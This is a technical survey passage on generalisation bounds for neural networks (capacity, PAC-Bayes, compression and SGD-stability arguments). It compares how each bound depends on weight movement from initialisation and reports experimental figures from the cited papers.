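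In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) used the initial weights as the reference matrices. They trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer of 64 to 32,768 units on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used no weight decay and stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 units were enough to fit the training set perfectly, but wider networks still had lower test error. As width increased, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues fell at first and then rose steeply.

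The cause is the sum over units. If each of H units moves by β, the layer moves a Euclidean distance of √H β, but the unit distances sum to Hβ, which is √H times as large. At 32,768 units, that is a factor of 181. Neyshabur and colleagues also proved that a factor of √H is unavoidable for a class limited only by its spectral norms, because its complexity is that large on some inputs.

They therefore measured individual hidden units instead of whole layers. For each unit h, β_h is the distance its incoming weights moved in training, and α_h is the length of its outgoing weights. Both shrank faster than 1/√H as the network widened. The distance the whole layer moved is the square root of the sum of the β_h², so it fell too, while the length of the hidden weights measured from zero eventually rose. A unit's final weights were almost perpendicular to its initial weights in small networks and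 almost parallel to them in the widest.

For c classes and inputs of length one, they bounded the Rademacher complexity of the loss by

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2c}+2}{\gamma\sqrt m}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_h(\beta_h+s_h)$$

where s_h is the typical size of the unit's weighted input w_h · x at the start. The idea of the proof is that each unit adds about as much complexity as two small linear models. The outgoing weights multiply a signal of size at most β_h + s_h, and the incoming weights move within a ball of radius β_h, with an effect on the output that α_h limits. If both α_h and β_h fall faster than 1/√H, the sum of the H products α_h β_h falls with width. Neyshabur and colleagues matched this part of the bound with a lower bound for networks that start at zero, so the sum is the right measure for that class, at least on the worst inputs.

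The theorem fixes every α_h and β_h before training. Covering all the values they might take adds a term of order √(H/m), which is about 0.8 for the widest network on 50,000 images. Neyshabur and colleagues computed the whole bound, including its constants. It was the only norm-based bound they tested that decreased as width grew, even for networks of about 100 million parameters. It was also vacuous, because the capacity it gave was much larger than the number of training examples. The bound therefore ranks networks of different widths correctly but guarantees nothing about any of them. Neyshabur and colleagues also left open whether training always ends at networks of low complexity.

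### Closeness alone is not enough

Magen and Shamir showed that the argument fails for some models of the form f(Wx), where W is a matrix within distance B of a reference W₀ and f is any fixed function whose output changes no faster than its input. When W₀ is zero, the number of examples needed to reach accuracy ε does not depend on the size of the matrix but grows roughly as 2 to the power B²/ε². For a single linear predictor, it grows only as B²/ε². Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of examples by four for the linear predictor and raises it to the fourth power for the matrix model.

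When W₀ is not zero, no fixed number of examples is enough for matrices of every size, even if W₀ has a very small spectral norm. Moving the centre of the ball therefore matters here, though it is harmless for one linear predictor. In a neural network f is less general, because the same non-linearity acts on each unit separately. When the non-linearity is also smooth, Magen and Shamir proved a bound for one hidden layer that depends on neither the width nor the number of inputs. The bound does not cover ReLU, which is not smooth, and they did not know whether smoothness was necessary.

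They also used their negative result to build a learning problem that SGD provably solves although uniform convergence fails. A large class of networks near the initial weights therefore does not prove that the network SGD finds will generalise badly.

### A bound below one for wide networks

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, kept the sum over units but removed the cost of fixing each unit's movement in advance. Their measure is a *path-norm*. The name refers to the paths that a signal can take through the network, and has nothing to do with the path length of training. For a network with one output and outgoing weights a_h, it is

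$$\kappa = \sum_{h=1}^{H}|a_h|\,\|w_h-w_h^0\|$$

where w_h and w_h⁰ are the final and initial incoming weights of unit h. A unit's movement counts only as much as the output listens to that unit.

The table compares the main terms of three bounds for a layer of 10,000 units. The outgoing weights are all 0.01, so their Euclidean norm is 1. In both rows the layer has moved a Euclidean distance of 5.

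| How the layer moved | Bartlett and colleagues: sum of unit distances × length of outgoing weights | Neyshabur and colleagues: Euclidean distance × length of outgoing weights | Lei and Xie: path-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit by 0.05 | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| One unit by 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.05 |

For one output, the path-norm is never larger than the Euclidean distance times the length of the outgoing weight vector. It is much smaller when a few units account for most of the movement. When all units move alike, the two are equal, and the advantage of Lei and Xie's bound is that it avoids the additional √(H/m) term in Neyshabur and colleagues' bound. With 262,144 units and 13,007 examples, that term alone is about 4.5.

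For inputs of length one, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Lei and Xie limit the gap in the average loss by

$$\frac{\|a\|\,s+\kappa}{\sqrt m}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector of outgoing weights and s is the typical length of the hidden layer's output at the start. The product ‖a‖s is the price of choosing new outgoing weights on top of the random hidden layer, and κ is the price of moving the hidden layer itself. Lei and Xie argue that the first price does not grow with width under the initialisation they use.

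The difficulty in the proof is that earlier work on path-norms relied on a special property of ReLU. Doubling a unit's weights doubles its output, so one can rescale every weight vector to length one and collect the lengths in a sum. This does not work for movement from a non-zero start, because doubling w_h − w_h⁰ does not double the change in the unit's output. Lei and Xie instead take these steps:

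1. They split the network's output into the part that the initial hidden layer would give and the change due to movement. The first part is a linear model in the outgoing weights, which is easy to bound.
2. They divide the units by how far they have moved, using a threshold proportional to κ/√H. The units below it number at most H, but each has moved so little that together they add only a constant times κ/√m.
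3. For every unit above the threshold, they divide the change in its output by the distance it moved, and multiply by that distance again. Summing the distances, weighted by the outgoing weights, gives κ. What remains is the largest normalised change of any single unit, so a maximum over units replaces a sum.
4. To bound that maximum, they sort the possible distances into shells, each reaching twice as far as the one before. Within a shell, the distance is known to within a factor of two, so dividing by it is harmless. A maximum over H units and all the shells costs only about the square root of a logarithm, where a sum could have cost a power of H.

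The final bound requires covering only three numbers in advance (the distance, the length of the outgoing weights and the path-norm), whereas Neyshabur and colleagues needed two for every unit. It also holds for any non-linearity with a bounded slope, so smoothness is unnecessary if one accepts a logarithm of the width in the bound.

Lei and Xie proved a lower bound for ReLU networks with one output. It matches, up to a logarithmic factor, their upper bound written as distance times the length of the outgoing weights. They take the hidden unit with the shortest initial weights, set the outgoing weights of all the others to zero, and let the remaining unit's weights vary within the allowed distance. That unit alone is about as complex as a linear model. The argument requires the allowed distance to be large enough to bring this unit's weights to zero. Because the lower bound matches the version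 of the upper bound that uses the length of the outgoing weights, it does not show that the path-norm version is the best possible for a particular trained network.

Lei and Xie trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 in MNIST (13,007 training images) and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000). The hidden layer ranged from 64 units to 262,144 on MNIST and 131,072 on CIFAR-10, and they repeated each run with five random seeds. The widest MNIST network had about 268 million hidden weights, some 20,000 per training image. The path-norm measured from the initial weights was much smaller than the one measured from zero and hardly changed with width. With every constant included, their bound stayed below 1 at all widths on both tasks, which was not true of any earlier bound they computed.

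This is the best numerical result for the capacity argument, but a bound below 1 can still be weak. On a balanced task with two classes, tossing a coin gives an error of 50%, so a bound between 0.5 and 1 guarantees less than guessing achieves. Part of the bound also doesn't depend on movement. With 13,007 images and 95% confidence, their formula gives at least 0.12 even for a network whose weights have not moved at all. By comparison, Bartlett and colleagues note that a variety of methods reach about 1% test error on all ten MNIST digits.

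The training runs were also short. They ended when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Lei and Xie do not report how the bound behaves in networks trained for longer, to a perfect fit, or in networks trained on random labels. A network that fits random labels in a two-class task with a margin above 1 has a gap of about 50 points, so by the theorem its bound must, with high probability, be at least 0.5. Such a network needs a larger path-norm or larger outgoing weights to fit the labels.

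Lei and Xie list deep and convolutional networks as open problems. Closeness to initialisation has been hardest to use in deep networks, because a small change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports that earlier analyses of networks near initialisation usually include a factor that grows exponentially with depth. The paper gives a Rademacher bound without explicit dependence on depth, though Lei and Xie class it among results for lazy training. For networks of practical size, *Bound to Disagree* (2026) still describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, and *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026), published a month after Lei and Xie's result, describes bounds from Rademacher complexity and spectral norms the same way.

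## The PAC-Bayes argument

The capacity argument has to allow for the worst network within some distance of the starting weights. PAC-Bayes theory instead limits the average error of a whole cloud of networks, at a price that depends on how far this cloud lies from another one chosen before training. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error.)

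*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) explains that the clouds are needed because the distance between two single points gives no useful guarantee on its own. Suppose the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance in weight space. The gap between the true loss and the training loss at the final weights is then at most the gap at the start plus 2L times the distance. But the training loss can fall by at most L per unit. The resulting upper bound on the true loss therefore gets worse as the weights move away from their starting point, and is best for the untrained network.

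### Prior, posterior and the bound

A PAC-Bayes bound compares two probability distributions over weight settings. We fix the *prior* P without looking at the examples used to compute the bound, while the *posterior* Q can depend on those examples in any way. Despite the names, Q need not be derived from P by Bayes' rule. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) stress in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* that the prior is only a reference distribution and the posterior is unrestricted. Each distribution defines a noisy network, which draws a new set of weights for every prediction.

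The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q lies from P. If q and p are their densities, it is the average of the log ratio over weights drawn from Q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of Q from P is zero when the two distributions are the same, and large when Q puts most of its probability on weights that are improbable under P. If P gives equal probability to each of a million networks and Q gives all its probability to one of them, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

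David McAllester proved the first bound of this kind in 1999. In the form that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set S, every posterior Q satisfies

$$\text{error}(Q)\;\le\;\text{error}_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here m is the number of training examples, error(Q) is the noisy network's average error on new data, and error_S(Q) is its average error on the training set. The proof takes four steps:

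1. For any single network fixed in advance, the training error is close to the true error on most training sets. More exactly, the average of exp(2m × gap²) over training sets is at most 2√m, provided there are at least eight examples.
2. P does not depend on the training set, so the same limit holds for networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average of exp(2m × gap²) over P exceeds 2√m/δ on at most a fraction δ of training sets.
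3. For any function g, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(g) under P. Putting 2m × gap² in place of g limits its average under Q to KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ).
4. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Dividing by 2m and taking the root gives the bound.

Q enters only in the third step, after the chance event has happened, so one can choose Q after seeing the data.

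### From divergence to distance

Now let P be a normal distribution centred on the initial weights w₀, with standard deviation σ for every weight, and let Q have the same spread but be centred on the final weights w_T. The normalising constants of the two densities cancel, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2-\|w-w_T\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A draw from Q is w = w_T + σξ, where each entry of ξ is a standard normal number. Substituting it turns the numerator into ‖w_T − w₀‖² + 2σ ξ·(w_T − w₀). The second term averages to zero, so

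$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w_T-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The number of weights no longer appears in the bound. Ignoring the small logarithm, the gap is at most about ‖w_T − w₀‖/(2σ√m), so the bound depends on the distance relative to the noise.

For weights that move a distance of 5 in training on 60,000 examples, the bound at 95% confidence depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.1, the divergence is 1,250 and the allowed gap is about 0.10. With σ = 0.01, the divergence is 125,000 and the allowed gap is about 1.02, which is vacuous.

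One cannot simply pick a large σ, because the bound also includes the noisy network's training error. In a network with a million weights, adding noise of σ = 0.1 to every weight moves the weight vector a distance of about 100, twenty times as far as it moved in training. The training error can stay low under this much noise only if most directions in weight space hardly affect the output.

Weights with this tolerance are called *flat minima*. Roy and Džiugaitė (2017), in the talk *Deep Neural Networks*, describe them as weights whose training error is insensitive to large perturbations. The idea goes back to the 1990s, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that one can write the weights of a flat minimum with fewer digits and do little harm. In the bound, flatness can make up for distance from the start, so a network that has moved twice as far gets the same guarantee if it tolerates twice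 the noise. Both quantities can change while the function stays the same, since in a ReLU network one can scale up a unit's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing ones to match. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*.

### The guarantee covers a noisy network

Deployed networks don't redraw their weights for each prediction, so the guarantee has to carry over to the fixed network at the centre of the noise distribution. For a linear classifier it does, but the bound on the error doubles. The example from the capacity argument had 10,000 examples, inputs of length one, a distance of 5 and a margin of at least 1 on every training example. With σ = 0.4 the divergence is 78. The noise shifts each output by a normal amount with standard deviation 0.4, so it flips a training prediction at most 0.6% of the time, and McAllester's bound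 limits the noisy classifier's error to 7.2%. Whenever the fixed classifier is wrong on an input, the noisy one is wrong at least half the time, so the fixed classifier's error is at most 14.4%, close to the 14% allowed by the Rademacher bound.

The last step fails in a deep network because noise in several layers does not push the output up and down equally. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) report in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that most attempts to transfer a non-vacuous bound from the noisy network to the one SGD found have failed. The noise must be smaller for the two networks to agree, but halving σ quadruples the divergence.

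### Dziugaite and Roy's experiment

Dziugaite and Roy did the calculation for real networks in 2017. They turned MNIST into a two-class task, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained networks with one to three hidden ReLU layers for 20 passes through the data, using SGD with momentum, and each reached a training error of 0.2% or less.

They then minimised the bound itself. Their posterior had a separate mean and variance for each weight, and the means started at the weights SGD had found. The prior was centred on the random initial weights, with a single variance λ for all weights. For 200,000 steps they followed the gradient of the noisy network's training loss plus the square-root term, drawing new noise at each step. The theorem requires a prior fixed in advance, so they restricted λ to a list of values and split the failure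 probability among those values.

For the final figures they used a sharper form of the theorem. With kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−b)), which is the KL divergence between two biased coins, the version in Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\text{error}_S(Q)\,\|\,\text{error}(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m}$$

The bound is the largest true error that satisfies this inequality. The improvement is greatest when the training error is near zero. If the noisy network in the example above made no training errors, the limit on its true error would be 2.1% instead of 10% at σ = 0.1, and 88% instead of 102% at σ = 0.01. The 88% limit is technically not vacuous, but guessing among ten classes would give about the same error.

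| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, SGD network | Test error, noisy network | Bound | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% | 5,144 |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% | 5,977 |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% | 5,791 |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% | 6,534 |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% | 8,558 |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% | 7,861 |
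| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 135.2% | 201,131 |

The bounds hold with probability 96.5%. On true labels they are all far below the 50% error of random guessing, for networks with 6 to 43 parameters per training image. On random labels the divergence is about forty times as large and the bound is necessarily vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy also tried a Rademacher bound based on path-norms measured from zero. It became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, even though they had made the initial weights 400 times smaller to tighten it.

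The bounds are still five to six times the noisy network's error, and they don't rank the networks well. The network with three hidden layers had the lowest test error and one of the highest bounds. Widening two hidden layers from 300 to 1,200 units left the test error unchanged but raised the divergence by 48%. The table also cannot tell us how much of this cost is due to distance. When the noise differs from weight to weight, the divergence is

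$$\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\lambda}+\frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{s_i}{\lambda}-1-\ln\frac{s_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

where w is the posterior mean and s_i is the variance of weight i. The sum is the price of noise that does not match the prior's, and Dziugaite and Roy report only the total.

Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the initial weights because of a symmetry. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, moves the weight vector a long way but leaves the function unchanged. A prior centred on zero spreads its probability equally over an enormous number of these copies of the same network. The random initialisation determines which unit is which, and training rarely changes this. Dziugaite and Roy found that centring the prior on the initial weights gave much better bounds than centring it on zero.

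The optimised cloud is also not centred on the SGD weights, because optimising the bound moved the means. Dziugaite and Roy say they could not have got bounds this tight without moving them. To check how far the centre had shifted, they drew 10,000 networks from the final posterior and measured distances in units of each weight's noise. On true labels, the SGD network lay closer to the centre than every one of the draws. This test is lenient because, with 471,000 weights, practically every draw has a root-mean-square distance from the centre of very nearly one standard deviation per weight, so a network that was off by 0.9 standard deviations in every weight would pass. The experiment is good evidence that a large region of low error exists near the SGD solution and not too far from the start, but it does not bound the error of the SGD solution itself.

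### Priors trained on part of the data

The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on others. One can therefore split the training set in two, train a network on the first part, centre the prior on that network's weights, and compute the bound on the second part only, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) describes. The posterior can still learn from all the data.

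This moves the reference point from the random start to weights w_α, found with a fraction α of the examples. For a given σ, the bound then depends on

$$\frac{\|w_T-w_\alpha\|^2}{(1-\alpha)\,m}$$

Using some of the data to choose the prior shortens the distance from the prior to the trained weights, but it leaves fewer examples to divide by in the bound. When half the data is used this way, the bound improves only if the distance falls by more than 29%.

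Dziugaite and colleagues built an example in which only a data-dependent prior gives a useful bound. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples in a single pass, with learning rate 1/t at step t. Most input dimensions are pure noise, which accumulates in the weights. Because the early steps are the largest, the first few examples largely decide where the weights end, and those examples differ from one training set to the next. No reference point chosen in advance is close to all the possible end points, so the bound is vacuous even if the prior is chosen with exact knowledge of the data distribution. With a prior that depends on the first 24 examples, the bound is about 0.15. The noise adds to the squared distance in proportion to the sum of the squared learning rates, and the first 24 steps account for 98% of that sum, so setting aside about a quarter of the examples for the prior removes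 nearly all the unpredictable movement.

They found something similar in real networks. Two independent SGD runs can end at quite different weights, even on the same data. So they started a run on all the data and a run on part of it from the same initial weights, and fed both the same first examples in the same order. The final weights of the full run could then be predicted fairly well from the partial run. On MNIST they computed an error bound of about 11% for a noisy network centred exactly on the weights that SGD found with all the data, compared with a previous best published figure of 46%. This removes the objection that the optimised centre is not the SGD solution, though the guarantee still covers only the noisy network. The bound was looser the further they had trained the network towards zero training error, which suggests that late training moves the weights in ways that cannot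 be predicted from part of the data.

Letting the posterior move and minimising the bound directly gave a bound of about 23% on CIFAR-10 for a noisy residual network with about 20% error. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave about 16% error.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared the two kinds of prior by training noisy networks with four objectives. The table gives the tightest bound in each case.

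| Network and data | Centre of the prior | Bound | Test error, noisy network | Test error, network at the prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Random start | 31.6% | 9.2% | 87.9% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Trained on half the data | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Random start | 21.7% | 5.1% | 94.8% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Trained on half the data | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
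| 15-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Trained on 70% of the data | 16.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |

With the prior centred on the random initial weights, the divergence penalty kept the posterior so close to them that the network learned poorly. The fully connected network's error was 9.2%, against 1.5% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Weakening the penalty in the convolutional network cut the error from 5.1% to about 3% but raised the bound on the error from 21.7% to 28.2%.

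With a trained prior the bounds are close to the true error because, as the last column of the table shows, the network at the prior's centre was already as good as the final one on MNIST and within 0.2 points of it on CIFAR-10. Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that such bounds roughly match what one would get by training on the first part of the data and testing on the second, with "almost no learning at the posterior level". The result for the fully connected network on MNIST supports this objection. If the network at the prior's centre got 2.0% wrong on the 30,000 images it had not trained on, a plain test-set calculation would certify an error of at most about 2.3%, which is tighter than the PAC-Bayes figure of 2.8% and holds for a fixed network.

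Dziugaite and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree with Nagarajan that a held-out test bound explains nothing. They were interested in how well part of the data predicts the final weights, which is a fact about SGD. That defence holds for their experiment with the SGD weights. It does little to defend the tightest bounds, which measure the short last stretch of training and do not account for the long move from the random start to the prior's centre, during which the network learned almost everything.

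Picard-Weibel and colleagues also proved, more generally, that for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best guarantee any posterior can achieve depends only on how the training error is distributed among networks drawn from the prior. In one of their illustrations, with 500 training examples, a prior that splits its probability equally between a classifier with no training error and one with 50% training error leads to a guarantee of 6.2%. A prior that puts all its probability on a single classifier with 10% training error leads to 15.5%. The first prior leads to the better guarantee, despite its higher average error of 25%, because the guarantee depends on how much probability the prior gives to good classifiers.

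If a fraction p of the prior's networks fit the training set perfectly, the posterior confined to them has a divergence of ln(1/p), however they are arranged in weight space. Distance from initialisation therefore matters in a PAC-Bayes bound only as a way of estimating how often a random draw around the start would fit the data. The divergence of 1,250 in the example with σ = 0.1 corresponds to a required frequency of one network in 10⁵⁴³.

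### Compression bounds

A prior can be based on description length instead of distance from a centre. Suppose a fixed program turns strings of bits into networks, and the prior gives a network with a b-bit description a probability of about 2^(−b). The posterior can then put all its probability on one network, so the guarantee covers that network without added noise. The divergence is about b ln 2, plus a small term for encoding the length. The divergences that Dziugaite and Roy obtained on true labels are equivalent to 7,400 to 12,300 bits, for networks with up to 2.4 million parameters.

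*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reports tighter bounds than any before it, and argues that compressibility alone can explain many generalisation properties of neural networks. If that is right, networks trained on structured data generalise because they have short descriptions, and the fact that some also end near their initial weights is at best a symptom of this.

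*Position* (2025), a critique of how fragile generalisation measures are, disputes that compression bounds explain generalisation. The original networks fit their training data almost perfectly, but the compressed ones do not. A bound that accepts a larger training error in return for a shorter description may therefore measure the compression scheme and not the network that SGD found. The KL divergence also stayed almost flat as the training set grew, whereas a good measure should respond to how hard the learning problem is. The objection to optimised posteriors applies here too, because the guarantee is for a substitute for the network that SGD found.

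In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned five language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to label a prompt and its answer as safe or unsafe. They used four safety datasets. The standard fine-tuning method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. On BeaverTails, the largest dataset, these corrections took 0.8 to 28 million bits to describe. LoRA's bounds were vacuous in every case, even with about 300,000 examples.

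Their own variant, LoRA-GT, trains between one and four numbers per layer and rounds them to a few allowed values with one shared scale. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, one number per layer at two bits each takes 64 bits and the scale takes another 16, so the whole change to the model fits in 80 bits. On BeaverTails, the bounds on the error rate were between 16.9% and 22.6% across the five models, and the error on test data was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than with LoRA. LoRA-GT gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss. The bounds stayed non-vacuous on the smallest dataset, which has 792 examples.

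The description adds little to the bound in these cases. On BeaverTails, even 528 bits (four numbers per layer at four bits each, plus the scale) would put the bound only about two points above a judge's training error, so most of the 17% to 23% is the judge's actual error. The description adds more with 792 examples, where a judge with an 80-bit change and no training errors would have a bound of about 8%.

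These bounds are more like those from trained priors than like Dziugaite and Roy's. The 80 bits describe the change from a model that was already a capable safety judge, so the bound does not explain how that model became capable. It is valid only if the starting model did not itself learn from the examples used for the bound. The bound still measures change from a starting point, but in bits rather than Euclidean length. These measures can disagree, because a change that moves billions of weights can have a very short description if a few numbers control it. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the tightness of the bound was much more closely related to description length than to model size.

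Other work from 2025 and 2026 applies non-vacuous bounds to other ways of adapting language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in which a program can check the model's answers. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers optimising the prompt with the weights fixed, where the choice of prior largely determines the bound. Under a uniform prior, a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a divergence of 230, and McAllester's bound is vacuous with 100 examples. If the prior gives each token of a sensible prompt a probability of one in twenty, as a language model might, the divergence falls to 60 and the bound on the generalisation gap to about 0.57.

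## The stability argument

The stability argument compares two training runs with each other, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far the trained weights lie from a reference chosen in advance. If replacing one photograph among 50,000 hardly changes the trained network, the network would do almost as well on that photograph without having trained on it, so it should do about as well on new photographs as on the ones it trained on. The proofs that SGD is stable in this sense rely on a limit on how far each step can move the weights.

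### Why stability limits the gap

Let A(S) be the weights that training on the set S produces, and f(w; z) the loss of weights w on an example z. Training is *ε-uniformly stable* if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in a single example, and for every possible example z,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(A(S);z)-f(A(S');z)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The average is over the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced the notion in 2002. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used a version for randomised algorithms to analyse SGD in *Train faster, generalize better*.

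Stability limits the expected gap between training and test loss. Suppose we replace z_i, the i-th of m training examples, with a fresh example z′ from the same source and retrain. Because z_i and z′ come from the same source, the retrained model's loss on z′ equals, on average, the original model's loss on z_i, which is a training loss. The original model's loss on z′ is a test loss. The two models' training sets differ in only one example, so by stability their losses on z′ differ by at most ε. This holds for every i, so the expected gap is also at most ε.

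The stability bound holds on average over training sets, so it is weaker than the capacity and PAC-Bayes guarantees, which hold for a given training set with high probability. It also limits the gap in the loss, not in the error rate.

### Two runs of SGD on a convex loss

Hardt and colleagues proved that SGD is stable when the loss is a convex function of the weights, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Linear models with squared loss or cross-entropy meet this condition, but deep networks do not. The proof also requires that the gradient on any single example has length at most L, and that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance in weight space. The proof compares two runs, on S and on S′, that start from the same weights and draw examples in the same order.

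1. The runs are identical until SGD first draws the example in which S and S′ differ.
2. When SGD draws an example that both sets contain, the distance between the runs does not grow, provided that the learning rate is at most 2/β. For the one-weight loss βw²/2, for instance, a step multiplies the distance by |1 − ηβ|, which is then at most 1.
3. With probability 1/m, SGD draws the example in which the sets differ. Each run takes a step of length at most ηL, at worst in opposite directions, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL.
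4. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηL/m per step. The loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{2L^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

The step budget is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With L = 1, 50,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.1, a run of 5,000 steps has a budget of 500, and the expected gap is at most 0.02. After 500,000 steps the bound is 2, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

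If each step uses one example, 5,000 steps cover only a tenth of the training set. With batches of 128, they make about 13 passes through it, which is more realistic. The limit on the drift per step stays the same, because a batch is 128 times as likely to contain the differing example, but that example contributes only 1/128 of the step.

Hardt and colleagues' limit no longer depends on training time when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least γ in every direction. Adding a penalty on large weights makes a convex loss strongly convex. Each shared step then brings the two runs closer together, so the drift levels off and the limit becomes 2L²/(γm).

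### Where movement enters

The path length of a run is at most L times its step budget, so the convex bound equals 2L/m times a cap on the path length. In the example with 5,000 steps, the cap is 500. The actual path length does not affect the bound. If the gradients shrink to almost nothing after 1,000 steps, the weights travel at most about a fifth of the cap, but the bound is still 0.02.

One can rerun the proof with actual step lengths in place of the cap. For SGD with one example per step, averaging over training sets and over the choice of swapped example gives

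$$\text{expected gap} \;\le\; \frac{2L}{m}\times\text{expected path length}$$

This version uses the movement measured along the training path, not the distance between the initial and final weights. A run whose weights moved for a long time and then returned to their initial values would have a large bound but no generalisation gap.

### Non-convex losses

In a deep network, a step on a shared example can push the two runs apart. For the one-weight loss −βw²/2, each step of size η multiplies the distance between them by 1 + ηβ. Over a whole run, the factor can reach exp(β × the sum of the step sizes), which is about 10²¹⁷ when β = 1 and the step sizes sum to 500.

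Hardt and colleagues controlled this growth in two ways. They required the learning rate at step t to be at most c/t for some constant c, so that the budget grows only as c ln T and the exponential becomes a power, T^(βc). They also used the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it meets the differing example. The chance of meeting it in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/m. If it turns up later, the learning rate has already fallen and there is less time for the difference to grow. Choosing the best t₀ gives, for a loss between 0 and 1,

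$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1+1/(\beta c)}{m-1}\,\big(2cL^2\big)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}}\;T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}$$

With β = c = L = 1 and 50,000 examples, the bound after 500,000 steps is 0.04. This is smaller than the convex bound of 2 only because the learning rate has fallen to 0.000002 by then and the learning rates over all steps sum to about 14. If β is 10, the bound is about 3.6, which is vacuous. Learning rates that fall this fast are rare in practice because they make training very slow.

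Hardt and colleagues concluded that a model which fits its data in a reasonable number of steps will generalise. Their bounds rely on uniform stability, which covers every possible training set, including one with random labels. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, random labels took only a small constant factor longer to fit than true ones, but the generalisation gap rose from 14 points to 90. Both of Hardt and colleagues' bounds grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. If the random labels took three times as long to fit, a valid bound would have to be at least 90 points for them, and therefore at least 30 for the true labels, ignoring the difference between loss and error. Training time can therefore explain only part of the difference between the two runs.

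### What happened to two real runs

Hardt and colleagues also measured the drift between pairs of networks trained with the same random seed on training sets that differed in one example. They recorded the distance between the two networks' weights every 100 steps, for convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and for a recurrent language model on newspaper text.

The distance between the two runs grew sublinearly with the number of steps, although the theory allowed exponential growth. It also rose and fell with the generalisation gap. On ImageNet the runs separated considerably faster when the swapped example came early, which fits the importance in the proof of when training first encounters that example.

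Halving the learning rate roughly halved the generalisation gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10, where the network had no regularisation and the learning rate was constant. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because after the same number of passes through the data, a run with half the learning rate has usually fitted less of its training set, which also makes the gap smaller.

The stability argument requires only that two runs from the same initialisation end close to each other, which they can do even if both move far from where they started.

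### Momentum, homogeneous networks and wide networks

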